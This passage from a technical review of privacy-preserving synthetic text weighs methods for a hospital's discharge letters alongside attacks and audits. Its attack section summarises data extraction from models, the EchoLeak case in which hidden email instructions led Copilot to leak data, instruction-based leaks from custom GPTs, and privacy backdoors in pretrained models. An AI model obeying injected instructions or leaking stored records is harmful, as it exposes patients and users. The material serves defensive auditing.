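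Pooling the votes of similar candidates can help. If ten candidates about different rare diseases have five votes each, the group has 50, and the program needs to add noise of only 12 to that total. The hospital would then keep some letters about rare diseases, but it still couldn't tell which of the ten diseases its patients had.

Protecting patients instead of individual letters requires reducing the vote each letter casts when a patient has several. A patient whose four letters are nearest to four different candidates would give each candidate half a vote. The squares of these four votes add up to 1, so the noise needed is the same as for a patient with one letter and one full vote.

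Fine-tuning the model took over 1,700 hours, while Aug-PE used the same model to produce 100,000 reviews in 27 hours with one rewrite per text and in 139 hours with six. The hospital could also use a commercial model, because it can compute the embeddings and count the votes on its own machines and send out only prompts and synthetic text.

The votes can only choose among texts the public model has produced. *MAPLE* (2026) explains that the method progresses slowly when most private records are unlike the first candidates. Someone therefore has to write a good prompt without putting private details in it. The hospital could include its blank letter template in the prompt, which uses none of the privacy budget because the template contains no patient data.

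### Attributes first, then text

In a newer design, *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads each private text and fills in one row of a table. For a discharge letter, the columns might be age group, operation, length of stay and whether the patient went home with blood thinners. A DP algorithm made for tables then produces artificial rows, and a generator fine-tuned with DP turns each row into a letter. A further stage of reinforcement learning rewards the generator for following the row it receives.

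The table and the generator each use part of the privacy budget. Splitting the budget can still be worthwhile, because noise distorts counts of common attributes relatively little, and the generator's task is easier when it already has the main facts. This approach also lets the hospital request particular kinds of letter, such as 500 about patients over 80.

Reading the real letters to fill in the table uses none of the privacy budget, because the program never releases the original rows. However, the guarantee doesn't cover the text given to the reading model, which in the experiments was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, run by Google as an online service. A plain-language summary of *ACTG-ARL* lists hospitals among the institutions it could help, but a hospital would have to trust the provider with every letter or use a reading model on its own machines.

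### Steering a frozen model

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EPSVec*, compress a whole category of private records into a few lists of numbers. They pair each real text with an artificial one on the same general subject and run both through a model. At several of the model's layers, the program averages the activations for each text and takes the difference between the real and the artificial one. It then clips and averages these differences:

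v = (1/n) Σ clip(hᵢ,real − hᵢ,artificial) + noise

The result is called a dataset vector, v, which points from the model's usual style towards that of the real records. During generation, the program adds a multiple of v to the model's activations at every token, which makes the output more like the real records. With the paper's settings of 500 records per category and a clipping limit of 5.5, replacing one record changes the average by at most 2 × 5.5 / 500 = 0.022, so the noise can be small.

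EPSVec also gives the model two example texts, chosen from artificial candidates by a noisy vote like the one in Aug-PE. After that, the hospital could generate any number of letters of any length without using more of its privacy budget, and with about as much computation as ordinary generation.

If the hospital has more than 500 letters in a category, picking 500 at random strengthens the guarantee. For a random share q of the records, Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that

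ε = ε_examples + ln(1 + q(e^(ε_vector) − 1))

With 10,000 letters in a category, q is 0.05. The total ε, including 0.1 for choosing the examples, is then only about 0.77 for a vector that would have ε = 3 on its own.

An average of 500 letters can capture tone, structure and common topics, but it would probably lose details such as the rule "patients with kidney disease get the lower dose" unless the public model had already learned them. Category sizes also need care, as with DP fine-tuning. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes EPSVec, generates exactly as many records in each category as the real data contains, so the noise doesn't protect those counts.

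*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (Pang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that avoids training a model on private text. It applies DP to clusters of the private records' embeddings and uses the noisy results as targets. A diffusion language model then starts with a fully masked text and fills in tokens over many steps. At each step, the program compares several drafts and keeps the one whose embedding is nearest to the target. It then masks again some of the words that contribute little to the match or that the model predicted with low confidence, and the model fills these gaps in the next step.

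### Protecting named secrets

The DP methods described so far protect everything in a record, including harmless phrases that appear in thousands of letters. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Secret-Protected Evolution for Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation*, change private evolution so that the guarantee covers only specified secrets. This guarantee is weaker than the one Aug-PE gives for the whole record, but the method needs less noise and less computation.

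It suits data in which the secrets are easy to list, such as account numbers. Secrets in a discharge letter are harder to list. The hospital could include names, addresses and diagnoses but miss the sentence saying that the patient fell from the church tower while repairing the clock, which would identify him to anyone in his village. Ponomareva and colleagues consider it unrealistic at present to protect every individual secret, because software would have to recognise what counts as a secret and where it begins and ends in the text.

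### Removing names, paraphrasing and prompting

The oldest approach is de-identification, in which software or staff delete names, addresses and other identifying details or replace them with labels. It is cheap and keeps almost all the medical content. However, someone can often identify a patient by linking the remaining details to another source. Ages from 1 to 90, two sexes and 365 discharge dates allow 65,700 combinations. The hospital's 50,000 letters average fewer than one per combination, so a neighbour who knew a patient's age, sex and discharge date could often find the right letter. Ponomareva and colleagues call such methods increasingly inadequate, and Pang and colleagues point out that these methods have repeatedly failed against attacks that reconstruct the missing information.

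According to Ma and Rajtmajer, simple paraphrasing doesn't protect well against membership inference because it leaves the meaning largely intact. They compare their own method with RUPTA, a more careful approach in which a model rewrites each text repeatedly while one evaluator checks privacy and another checks usefulness. Neither simple paraphrasing nor RUPTA gives a DP guarantee. If a rewritten version of Mrs Jones's letter appears in the output when her letter is in the data, and nothing like it appears otherwise, no useful ε can bound the difference.

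A third option is to show a model a few real letters and ask for similar ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues include this as a comparison method with no privacy protection, using two random private texts in each prompt. The model may copy a name or an unusual sequence of events from the letters, even if the prompt tells it not to. If the hospital uses a commercial model, the provider also receives the real letters.

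A prompt with no real letters avoids both problems, since the output can't depend on patients whose data the model never received. But the generated letters would then reflect a generic hospital, which may differ from this one in its patients, treatments and style.

### What the guarantee covers in Private Seeds

Some methods use differential privacy for one step and ordinary precautions for the rest. Ma and Rajtmajer's method starts from real records, called private seeds, and masks details such as phone numbers. A model then writes five shortened versions of each seed. The program scores each version from 0 to 1 for similarity to the seed, adds noise to the scores and keeps the version with the highest noisy score. A language model generates new texts from the selected versions. Finally, the program discards texts that are too close to the real seeds or that look memorised, and masks personal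 details again.

The DP proposition in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* covers only the choice among the five versions, not the writing of them, although all five summarize the same real record. If each summary of Mrs Jones's letter mentions her rare disease and her fall at the lighthouse, the chosen version will mention them too, regardless of the noise. The last comparison with the real seeds isn't covered by the guarantee either, because it uses the private data again without noise.

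At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.8, while the scores differ by at most 1, so the program picks almost at random. A smaller ε makes the choice more random but doesn't remove anything from the five summaries. This may be why two of the models that Ma and Rajtmajer tested performed about equally well at ε = 4, 2 and 1. The masking and filtering may still make attacks harder, but only an audit can measure whether they do. A hospital that reported ε = 1 for this dataset would claim far more than the proposition proves.

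### Synthetic retrieval sources

Synthetic text needs to be more accurate in a retrieval source than in a training set. One synthetic letter with the wrong dose has little effect among 50,000 training examples, but a retrieval system might return that letter in response to a doctor's question.

Synthetic records should keep facts that many patients share, such as how long the hospital usually prescribes blood thinners after a hip replacement, and leave out facts that belong to one patient. Differential privacy separates the two by how many records contain a fact, regardless of what the fact means. A follow-up routine that appears in 3,000 letters will probably be kept, while a dangerous drug interaction that appears in five will probably be lost, even though doctors might have more reason to look up the interaction.

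A DP collection therefore can't be used to answer questions about a particular patient. Suppose that without Mrs Jones's letter there is a 0.1% chance that the synthetic collection names her and gives her correct medication. With the letter and ε = 1, the chance can rise to at most 0.27%, plus δ. Any algorithm whose output reliably answered such questions would break the DP guarantee. The collection could also mislead the doctor if it contained an invented patient called Mrs Jones, so the hospital should never mix synthetic and real letters in the same database.

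The methods differ in which facts they can pass on. Rewriting each document separately keeps most of its facts, including those about one person, but has no formal privacy guarantee. Private evolution is worse at passing on facts because it relies on those the public model has already learned. *ContinuousBench* (2026) found that private evolution can choose texts close in style to a private collection but can't reliably recover facts that the public model lacks. If the hospital had recently shortened a treatment from five weeks to four, private evolution might keep producing letters that describe a five-week treatment.

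Private prediction can pass on such a fact if enough real letters in a group contain it. Grouping letters by subject should help, since 100 letters about hip replacements give a model more consistent evidence than 100 letters on mixed subjects. But the program can't simply choose the groups by comparing private letters with each other, because that would be another use of the private data. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by grouping the records around centres taken from public data.

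The hospital could also keep the real letters in the retrieval source and make each answer private. Vinod and colleagues designed InvisibleInk with this use in mind, since a system can put each retrieved letter in its own prompt. The privacy loss then adds up with every question. By the formula above, a 20-token answer based on eight letters has a privacy loss of about ε = 2.9, and 100 such answers from the same letters have a total loss of about ε = 43. A synthetic collection uses its privacy budget once, and staff can then query it any number of times.

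### Choosing a method for the hospital

For the fine-tuning plan, the main choice is between DP fine-tuning and private evolution. Ponomareva and colleagues expect DP fine-tuning to give the best quality when there is enough data and computing power. They prefer it for more than 10,000 records and advise against it for fewer than 5,000 or when ε must be below 1. With patients as the unit of privacy, the hospital may have barely enough data.

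Private evolution is a sensible first attempt. Public models were probably trained on many texts like discharge letters, the hospital can supply its blank template, and the hospital doesn't have to train a generator. If the results miss too much of the local style, the hospital can fine-tune an open model with DP on its own machines, although the first attempt still counts towards the privacy budget.

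The hospital can also combine the two methods. It generates more letters than it needs with a DP fine-tuned model, then uses a noisy vote to choose those closest to the real ones. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest giving most of the privacy budget to the fine-tuning, for example 9 out of a total ε of 10. Removing names first is an easy extra precaution, especially for details that several patients' letters share. For rare diseases, doctors could write a few invented letters without using any patient's record.

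The retrieval plan still needs the real letters. The outside medical guidance is already public, so replacing it with synthetic text would add errors without protecting anyone.

| Method | Access needed | What the formal guarantee covers | Real records needed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP fine-tuning | Model's parameters | Records used in fine-tuning | Preferably more than 10,000 | High for training, then ordinary generation |
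| Private prediction (InvisibleInk) | Score for every possible next token | Records placed in prompts | About 12 per 400-token text at ε = 10, or 100 at ε = 1 | One model run per real record in the group, for every token |
| Private evolution (Aug-PE) | Text output only | Records that contribute votes | Can work with fewer than 1,000 | Grows with the number of rounds and rewrites |
| Attributes first (ACTG-ARL) | Model's parameters, plus a trusted model to read the records | Records used for the table and generator | Tested on 29,000 and 240,000 | DP fine-tuning, plus reading every record |
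| Dataset vector (EPSVec) | Model's activations | Records used for the examples and vector | 500 per category in tests | One pass over the records, then ordinary generation |
| Secret-Protected Evolution | Text output only | Specified secrets | Tested on reviews and medical abstracts | Lower than Aug-PE |
| Private Seeds | Text output, plus a small model to train | Choice among five summaries of each record | One for each starting text | Slightly lower than Aug-PE in tests |
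| Removing names | No language model required | Nothing | Any number | Low |
| Paraphrasing | Text output only | Nothing | One per synthetic text | One or more rewrites per record |
| Prompting with real examples | Text output only | Nothing | A few per prompt | Ordinary generation |

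## Privacy attacks on real records and on synthetic substitutes

Replacing the hospital's letters with synthetic ones is worthwhile only if attackers learn less from the synthetic letters than from the real ones, or from a model trained on the real ones. Researchers measure the difference by attacking both.

### Text recovered from trained models

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered memorised text from GPT-2, an early public model. They generated a large amount of output, picked out passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability, and confirmed that more than 600 of them came from its training data. Some contained names and phone numbers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually began producing other text, and for about $200 the researchers collected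 more than 10,000 memorised passages.

Some more recent commercial models have memorised most of a book. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word after its restrictions were bypassed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% without any bypass, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4%. But copies and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the web, so we can't infer from these figures how often a model would reproduce a letter that appeared only once in its training data.

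Fine-tuning is closer to the hospital's plan. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned a Google model with 12 billion parameters on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They mixed in 3,000 canaries and kept another 3,000 out for comparison. For each canary c, they measured how much fine-tuning had raised its probability:

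s(c) = ln Pr(c | fine-tuned model) − ln Pr(c | original model)

When each canary appeared ten times in the training data, this score perfectly separated one type of canary from those left out of the data. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities can therefore find out whether the model was trained on a known text without needing a clever prompt.

### Documents recovered from retrieval systems

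An attacker can extract a letter from a retrieval system by asking a question that fetches it, then telling the model to repeat the text in its input. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tried this on 25 customised versions of ChatGPT whose makers had uploaded documents. All 25 leaked text within two queries. With 100 queries, the researchers recovered 41% of a book of 77,000 words and 3% of a collection of 1.57 million words. The 3% amounts to about 47,000 words, more than the roughly 32,000 recovered from the book.

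The attacker doesn't always need an account. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email, it could follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that it had affected no customers. A hospital that lets an assistant search its real letters therefore has to control where the assistant can send data, as well as who can retrieve each letter.

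### Poisoning that makes a model leak more

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who poisoned less than 0.1% of a training set could make privacy attacks on other people's records 10 to 100 times more effective. The poison makes the victim's record more of an outlier, so the model has to memorise it instead of relying on a general pattern.

An attacker can also tamper with a model before the victim downloads it. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered pretrained models so that fine-tuning stored individual training examples in the parameters, where the attacker could later reconstruct them. When the victim trained with DP, the tampering pushed the actual leakage close to the maximum that the DP guarantee allows. Developers sometimes accept a large ε because known attacks recover far less than it permits, but this result shows that doing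 so is risky when the pretrained model comes from an untrusted source.

### Early attacks on synthetic data

*Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2022), the first broad challenge to synthetic data, compared what an attacker could infer from real tabular records and from synthetic versions made by several generators, some of them with differential privacy. The study found that synthetic data either failed to stop the attacks or lost much of its usefulness, and that nobody could reliably predict which records would stay exposed. Outliers were particularly at risk. Ponomareva and colleagues still describe the belief that synthetic data is inherently private as common and dangerous.

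Text is harder to attack than a table because it has no columns of values to count and average. It was therefore unclear how much an attacker could learn from synthetic text without access to the model that generated it.

### Detecting a record from synthetic text alone

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, tested how well an attacker who has a particular text, such as Mrs Jones's letter, can tell whether it was in the private data. The attacker sees only the synthetic text and can't query the model that generated it.

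They tried two ways of scoring a record. One finds the 25 synthetic texts most similar to the record and averages their similarity, measured either by shared words or by embeddings. The other counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and uses the counts to estimate how likely each word in the record is to follow the one before it:

Pr(w | v) = (count of "v w" + 1) / (count of "v" + V)

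Here v is the previous word, w is the next one and V is the number of different words. The attacker multiplies these probabilities to get the record's score. The added 1 prevents a single unseen pair from making that score zero. A record of 50 words has 49 pairs, so if training on it made each pair 1% more likely, its score would rise by a factor of 1.01⁴⁹, or about 1.6.

Records in everyday language score well whether or not they were in the training data. To correct for this, Meeus and colleagues trained four more generators, two with the record and two without, and divided the record's original score by its average score across the four generators' output. Few real attackers would have the data this requires, but an auditor looking for the worst case can reasonably assume that an attacker does.

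The private data was either 43,296 excerpts from film reviews or 120,000 news articles. The researchers prepared 1,000 canaries, added about half of them to the data 12 times each, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on the result. The table gives AUROC scores for telling the added canaries from those left out, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Private data and canaries | Attack on the model | Synthetic text: word pairs | Synthetic text: shared words | Synthetic text: embeddings |
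|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary text | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Film reviews, unusual text | 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| News, ordinary text | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| News, unusual text | 0.996 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

An attacker who sees only the synthetic text does better than chance but much worse than one who can query the model. Meeus and colleagues had to repeat a canary roughly 8 to 16 times as often to make an attack on the synthetic text as strong as one on the model. Even with 16 repetitions, the word-pair attack found only 4% to 10% of the canaries at a 1% false-positive rate. Keeping the model private and releasing only its output therefore gives real but incomplete protection.

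### Why ordinary canaries understate the risk

Auditors usually build canaries from strange text, because a model has to memorise a strange sentence to predict it. This works well when the attacker can query the model about that sentence. But a generator asked for an ordinary film review is unlikely to produce anything like a string of random words, even if it has memorised one. When Meeus and colleagues made their canaries stranger, the attack on the model worked better, while the attack on the synthetic text eventually fell to near chance. An auditor who used only the strangest canaries would wrongly conclude that the synthetic text leaked almost nothing.

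They therefore designed canaries with an ordinary opening, which resembles text the generator is likely to write, and an unusual ending, which gives it something to memorise. With overall strangeness held constant, the best canary of this kind for film reviews reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for one without an ordinary opening and 0.74 for entirely ordinary text. The gain for news was smaller, and one length of opening made the canaries harder to detect than no ordinary opening did.

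The leaked information was spread thinly through the synthetic text. In one test, the synthetic reviews contained an average of 29.6 of a canary's word pairs when the canary had been in the training data, and 28.0 when it had not. Runs of eight words from the canary almost never appeared in either case, so someone reading the reviews would not have noticed the leak.

### A second model as the attacker

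Mitchell and colleagues reasoned that a language model could detect subtler traces than a count of word pairs could. If a canary slightly influenced many synthetic emails, training a model on those emails would combine the influences in its parameters. The researchers used their fine-tuned model to generate 100,000 synthetic emails, trained a second model on them, and attacked the second model with the probability score described above.

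They also changed how they made canaries, asking a language model for realistic company emails at a high temperature, which makes the wording more random. This doesn't require any private data, so an auditor can read the canaries and repeat them freely. The results below are the shares of canaries detected at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Canary | Repetitions | Word pairs | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
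| Real emails kept out of the main data | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Generated, temperature 1 | 10 | 1.4% | 18.0% |
| Generated, temperature 2 | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Generated, temperature 1 | 3 | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Generated, temperature 2 | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The word-pair attack looks weaker here than in Meeus and colleagues' tests partly because it had no extra generators for comparison. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to audit the one dataset that an organisation would release.

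Given the first 50 tokens of a canary, the second model also predicted the next ten correctly, or nearly so, more often when the canary had been in the original training data. An attacker who already has the opening of a letter might therefore reconstruct some of the rest from synthetic text. As in the earlier experiment, attacks on the original fine-tuned model were much stronger.

The attack's success depended heavily on repetition. At three repetitions it barely beat chance, and Mitchell and colleagues did not report attacks on synthetic emails from canaries that appeared once. Most discharge letters are unique, but the hospital may have filed several copies of one letter or repeated the same paragraph about a patient at every visit. Removing duplicates before training would be an easy precaution.

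### Unusual patients and differential privacy

*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) tested real records that appeared only once, focusing on those that were unusual in their dataset because an average over everyone could hide a serious risk to a few. The data included 604 hospital discharge summaries, 5,102 posts and comments about drug side effects, 3,876 items of financial news and 4,942 EU legal documents. The paper tested DP fine-tuning, Aug-PE and EPSVec, all using models with 1 billion parameters.

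For each setting, they generated 100 synthetic datasets, about half of them from private data that contained one target record. They then tried 32 ways of scoring the target, based on wording or embeddings, and reported the most successful one.

Fine-tuning without DP leaked badly. On three of the four datasets, the best of 32 scores reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83 and found 34% to 61% of the targets at a false-positive rate of up to 5%. Lucky selection doesn't fully explain this, because a combined attack whose weights were fitted on separate data still reached 0.76 to 0.79. A record therefore doesn't always need ten copies to be detectable. The private datasets were small, which may have given each record more influence than a single email had among Enron's hundreds of thousands.

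The discharge summaries looked safer at first, with an AUROC of 0.64 for outliers, but the AUROC rose to 0.77 when Sun and colleagues instead chose patients with at least eight of the conditions recorded in the dataset. An audit that tests only one kind of unusual patient can therefore miss another kind that is more exposed.

With DP fine-tuning, at ε between 0.5 and 4, the best AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.65. Sun and colleagues conclude that some leakage remains at every setting, which may be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it. With about 50 targets present and 50 absent, the AUROC of a score with no predictive power would typically differ from 0.5 by around 0.05 by chance, and the best of 32 independent scores of this kind would average about 0.6. The real scores overlap, so choosing the best of them raises the AUROC somewhat less. Still, on some datasets the AUROC rose as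 ε fell, whereas real leakage should decrease.

Their finding that DP leaves risk concentrated on a few people needs the same caution. Under DP fine-tuning, the most exposed tenth of the records typically accounted for 40% of the positive leakage. But if 30 records had purely random leakage scores, the top three would account for about 42% on average. Sun and colleagues also found that the exposed records changed between settings and that no feature of a record reliably predicted its exposure, as would also happen with random scores. There is some sign of real leakage, since 61% of records typically had positive scores, compared with about half expected by chance.

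A more direct comparison ran the same test on outliers and randomly chosen records. For the EU documents without DP, the attack found 50% of the outliers and 12% of the random records at a 5% false-positive rate. For the drug posts at ε = 4, it found 7% of the outliers and 3% of the random records. That difference could be due to chance, although outliers ranked higher across the full range of scores. DP removed most of the danger, but a hospital should still include its most unusual patients in any audit.

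### Real disclosures and coincidences

If a synthetic letter contains a phone number that belongs to one of the hospital's patients, the generator may have copied it from that patient's letter or invented a plausible local number that happened to be real. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, call a coincidental match a phantom disclosure.

An auditor can distinguish details copied from the training data from coincidental matches by randomly assigning each real record to a training group or a holdout group and generating synthetic data from the training group alone. The auditor then looks in the synthetic data for details that are rare in the real records, such as one person's phone number, an unusual run of words or an account with a distinctive meaning. Matches with the holdout group can't have come from the private training data, so the auditor can use them to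 estimate how often matches happen by coincidence.

In a financial dataset, 271 of 763 matches involving personal details were phantoms. Phantoms can arise because the generator has learned that most customers share an area code, or because it learned the format of phone numbers in pretraining. If the records were once public, the underlying model may also have been trained on the holdout group.

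If the hospital puts half its letters in each group and finds m matches, each involving a different letter, about m/2 should come from the training group by chance. Amin and colleagues' test treats the result as evidence of leakage, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, when the number from the training group is at least

m/2 + √(m × ln 20 / 2)

With 100 matches, the threshold is 62.2. If 60 came from the training group, the hospital could not rule out coincidence. If 90 did, the excess would also imply a minimum for the generator's true ε, whatever its developer claimed:

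ε ≥ ln(0.778 / 0.222) ≈ 1.25

The figure 0.778 is the observed share of 0.90 minus a margin of 0.122 for chance. If the developer had promised ε = 1, the audit would have found a violation.

This approach requires no canaries, extra generators or access to the model, so it works for both paraphrases and fine-tuned generators. When Amin and colleagues applied it to DP synthetic data, they still found a fair number of matches, but most were phantoms, which is consistent with the DP guarantees. A phantom can still cause trouble for a patient whose real number appears beside an invented diagnosis, however the number got there.

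### Why low similarity proves little

Many organisations check privacy by measuring how closely each synthetic record resembles its nearest real one. This check is worth doing because it catches outright copies, but it misses leakage that Meeus and colleagues detected through word pairs. Their similarity scores performed worse than the word-pair score on every dataset and type of canary, so a generator could pass a similarity check and still be vulnerable to a better attack.

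Similarity also depends on what the software compares. A synthetic letter about a lighthouse keeper with a rare muscle disease might share no long phrase with the real letter and still identify him. Two routine letters about different hip replacements might be almost identical because a doctor wrote both from the same template. A strict threshold on shared wording would reject the harmless hip replacement letter and could still accept the one that identifies the lighthouse keeper.

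Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers increasingly judge privacy by looking at the output. They examined papers from three leading AI conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found that those using synthetic data often mentioned privacy but rarely tested it. At ICML 2025, one of the three conferences, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data supported their privacy claims with a formal guarantee or a test attack. The search relied on keywords, and many authors use synthetic data for reasons unrelated to privacy, so these results don't show that the data was unsafe.

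Zhao and colleagues also compared seven commercial tools. Only one, DataCebo, stated an ε and came with an audit of its DP. Another relied on certificates for secure data handling, which cover how a company stores and processes records but not what its synthetic output reveals.

### Errors in published guarantees

A DP guarantee avoids having to guess which attack to test, but researchers can state it too broadly. In *Private Synthetic Text Generation with Diffusion Models*, Ochs and Habernal (2025) reexamined two influential 2022 papers on DP synthetic text, one by Yue and colleagues and one by Mattern and colleagues, and concluded that both relied on assumptions their datasets did not meet.

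Both papers treated each review as a separate record, although some people had written several. Ochs and Habernal found 54 reviewers with more than one review in the book reviews that Mattern and colleagues used. Some users also wrote several of the Yelp reviews that Yue and colleagues used, according to the documentation for those reviews. The stated ε can still be correct for a single review, but it overstates the protection for anyone who wrote more than one.

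The generator in both papers was a version of GPT-2, whose developers never published its full training data. The model may have been trained on the film and business reviews that the researchers treated as private. The guarantee doesn't cover that earlier training, which can also make synthetic data look better than it would for records that really were private. *SynBench* found signs of the same problem. Datasets estimated to overlap more with pretraining data tended to have both better synthetic text and more successful membership attacks.

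Ochs and Habernal also could not completely avoid the problem of repeated authors. Their four main datasets don't identify who wrote each text, so they built a fifth, from drug reviews, with only one text per author.

Programming errors can also break the DP guarantee. In *What do you want from theory alone?*, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024) audited six programs that generate DP synthetic tables. Their procedure detected known violations of the guarantee in four of them and found a new one in a program that had done well in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. The usual attacks, which saw only the synthetic data, were too weak to estimate the leakage well, so the auditors also needed access to the programs' inner workings and specially built worst-case datasets.

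### What an audit can establish

A successful attack proves a leak only if the auditor has ruled out chance. A failed attack may have been too weak to detect one. Yue and colleagues planted canaries in their training data and found none in the output of their differentially private models. That is evidence against copying, but it doesn't rule out the subtler traces that later audits found.

Mitchell and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with so little noise that its formal privacy guarantee was practically meaningless. With existing types of canary, leakage stayed below the threshold for concern, which was detecting 75% of members at a 25% false-positive rate. Some of their new high-temperature canaries crossed that threshold, so anyone who had tested only with the older types would have passed an unsafe model.

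Amin and colleagues argue that an audit that finds few matches can still be informative if it tests for the kinds of disclosure people worry about. The hospital could reasonably be reassured if it found no real names, phone numbers or distinctive case histories, but it would still not know what an attack based on word pairs or a second model might reveal.

An audit gives a lower limit on leakage, and a proof gives an upper limit. If the hospital's generator has a proven ε of 8 and the best attack implies an ε of at least 0.5, the true value is between 0.5 and 8. A better attack could raise the lower limit, and a better proof could reduce the upper one. The upper limit holds only if the program and the proof's assumptions are correct.

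An audit result that appears to exceed the upper limit also needs investigation. *SynBench* reports membership attacks that did better than the stated ε should allow and suggests exposure during pretraining as a possible cause. Its test used 100 synthetic datasets per setting and compared different records as members and non-members, so chance or differences between the records could also have contributed. Repeating the test with and without the same record would help separate these explanations from a programming error.

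### The legal test of anonymity

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about an identifiable person and excludes anonymous information. A person is identifiable if anyone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, considering the cost, time and technology required. A patient's name on a synthetic letter would be an obvious sign that the patient might be identifiable, but a letter without a name could still identify someone.

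The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI models in an opinion of December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The board expects regulators to judge this case by case. The opinion concerns models rather than synthetic datasets, so it applies most directly to the hospital's generator, but the same legal definition governs the letters the generator produces. Zhao and colleagues point out that European guidance rejects blanket claims of anonymity but rarely requires an attack-based audit or sets a numerical limit on risk.

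Whether synthetic data counts as personal data can also depend on who holds it. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, is not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it. A synthetic letter could therefore be personal data for a hospital that can compare it with its real letters, but not for an outside researcher who can't make that comparison and has no other reasonable way to identify anyone.

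Britain uses a similar definition. Its data protection regulator published guidance in March 2025 that includes a "motivated intruder" test. An organisation applying the test asks whether a determined and reasonably competent person without specialist skills could identify someone using resources such as the internet, public records and enquiries. For the hospital, that person might be a neighbour who remembers when a patient was admitted. Most of the experiments above assume an attacker who is stronger in some respects, because they have the exact text of a record and perhaps a collection of similar ones. A successful laboratory attack therefore doesn't automatically make a dataset personal data, but a neighbour may know things that the laboratory test left out.

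Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 Utah law as an example of US legislation that treats synthetic data as non-personal if it lacks direct identifiers. Under such a rule, a synthetic dataset could fall outside privacy law even if an attacker could still detect a patient in it.

A DP guarantee can support a claim of anonymity, but a regulator would need to know what the guarantee covers. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) arranges the relevant questions in a pyramid, with the value of ε and the unit of privacy at the top. These depend on lower layers, such as a correct algorithm and program, secure storage and control over who can see the original data. For example, a reported ε of 1 does not protect patients if the hospital leaves their real letters on an open server.

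Ponomareva and colleagues distinguish synthetic data made without any real records from synthetic data produced by a generator that has learned from real ones. A generic discharge letter written by a public model and a paraphrase of a real patient's letter are both synthetic, but the paraphrase could still be that patient's personal data.

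## Usefulness tests and deployed uses of synthetic records

A generic discharge letter from a public model exposes no patient's data, but it may be useless to the hospital. To measure usefulness, researchers usually train one model on real records and another on synthetic ones. They then test both on real records held out of all training, including the generator's.

### The main test

Suppose the hospital wants a classifier that reads each letter and picks the clinic that should follow it up. It sets aside all the letters about 1,000 patients, trains one classifier on the other real letters and a second on synthetic letters, and compares their scores on the letters it set aside. It has to split the collection by patient, because two letters about one person share so many details that a classifier could score well just by recognising the patient.

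Many researchers report an F1 score, which for one category is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the classifier's picks that are right and R is the share of true cases that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average over all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

A score means little without a baseline, such as the score of a classifier that ignores the text and always gives the commonest answer. The share of the real data's benefit that the synthetic data keeps is

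(synthetic score − baseline) / (real score − baseline)

Sun, Zahid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text*, tested DP fine-tuning and Aug-PE on specialist records. On posts about drug side effects, classifiers trained on real posts had an average F1 of 80.7 out of 100, compared with 41.8 for always giving the most common answer. Classifiers trained on text from DP fine-tuning at ε = 4 scored 41.6, so the synthetic posts gave no improvement over that baseline. Those trained on Aug-PE's posts scored 62.1, a gain over the baseline 52% as large as the gain from real posts.

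### Text that looks right and text that works

MAUVE measures how closely two collections of text resemble each other, on a scale where 1 is best. At ε = 4, the DP fine-tuned posts scored 0.42 against real posts and Aug-PE's scored 0.02, but the classifiers learned nothing from the DP fine-tuned posts.

Two of the generated posts suggest why. At ε = 0.5, the fine-tuned model wrote "I have had a few side effects", which is as short and casual as a real post but names no side effect. Aug-PE produced a long sentence listing side effects such as blurry vision, dry mouth and dizziness. It reads like a leaflet, but a classifier could learn from it what side effects are.

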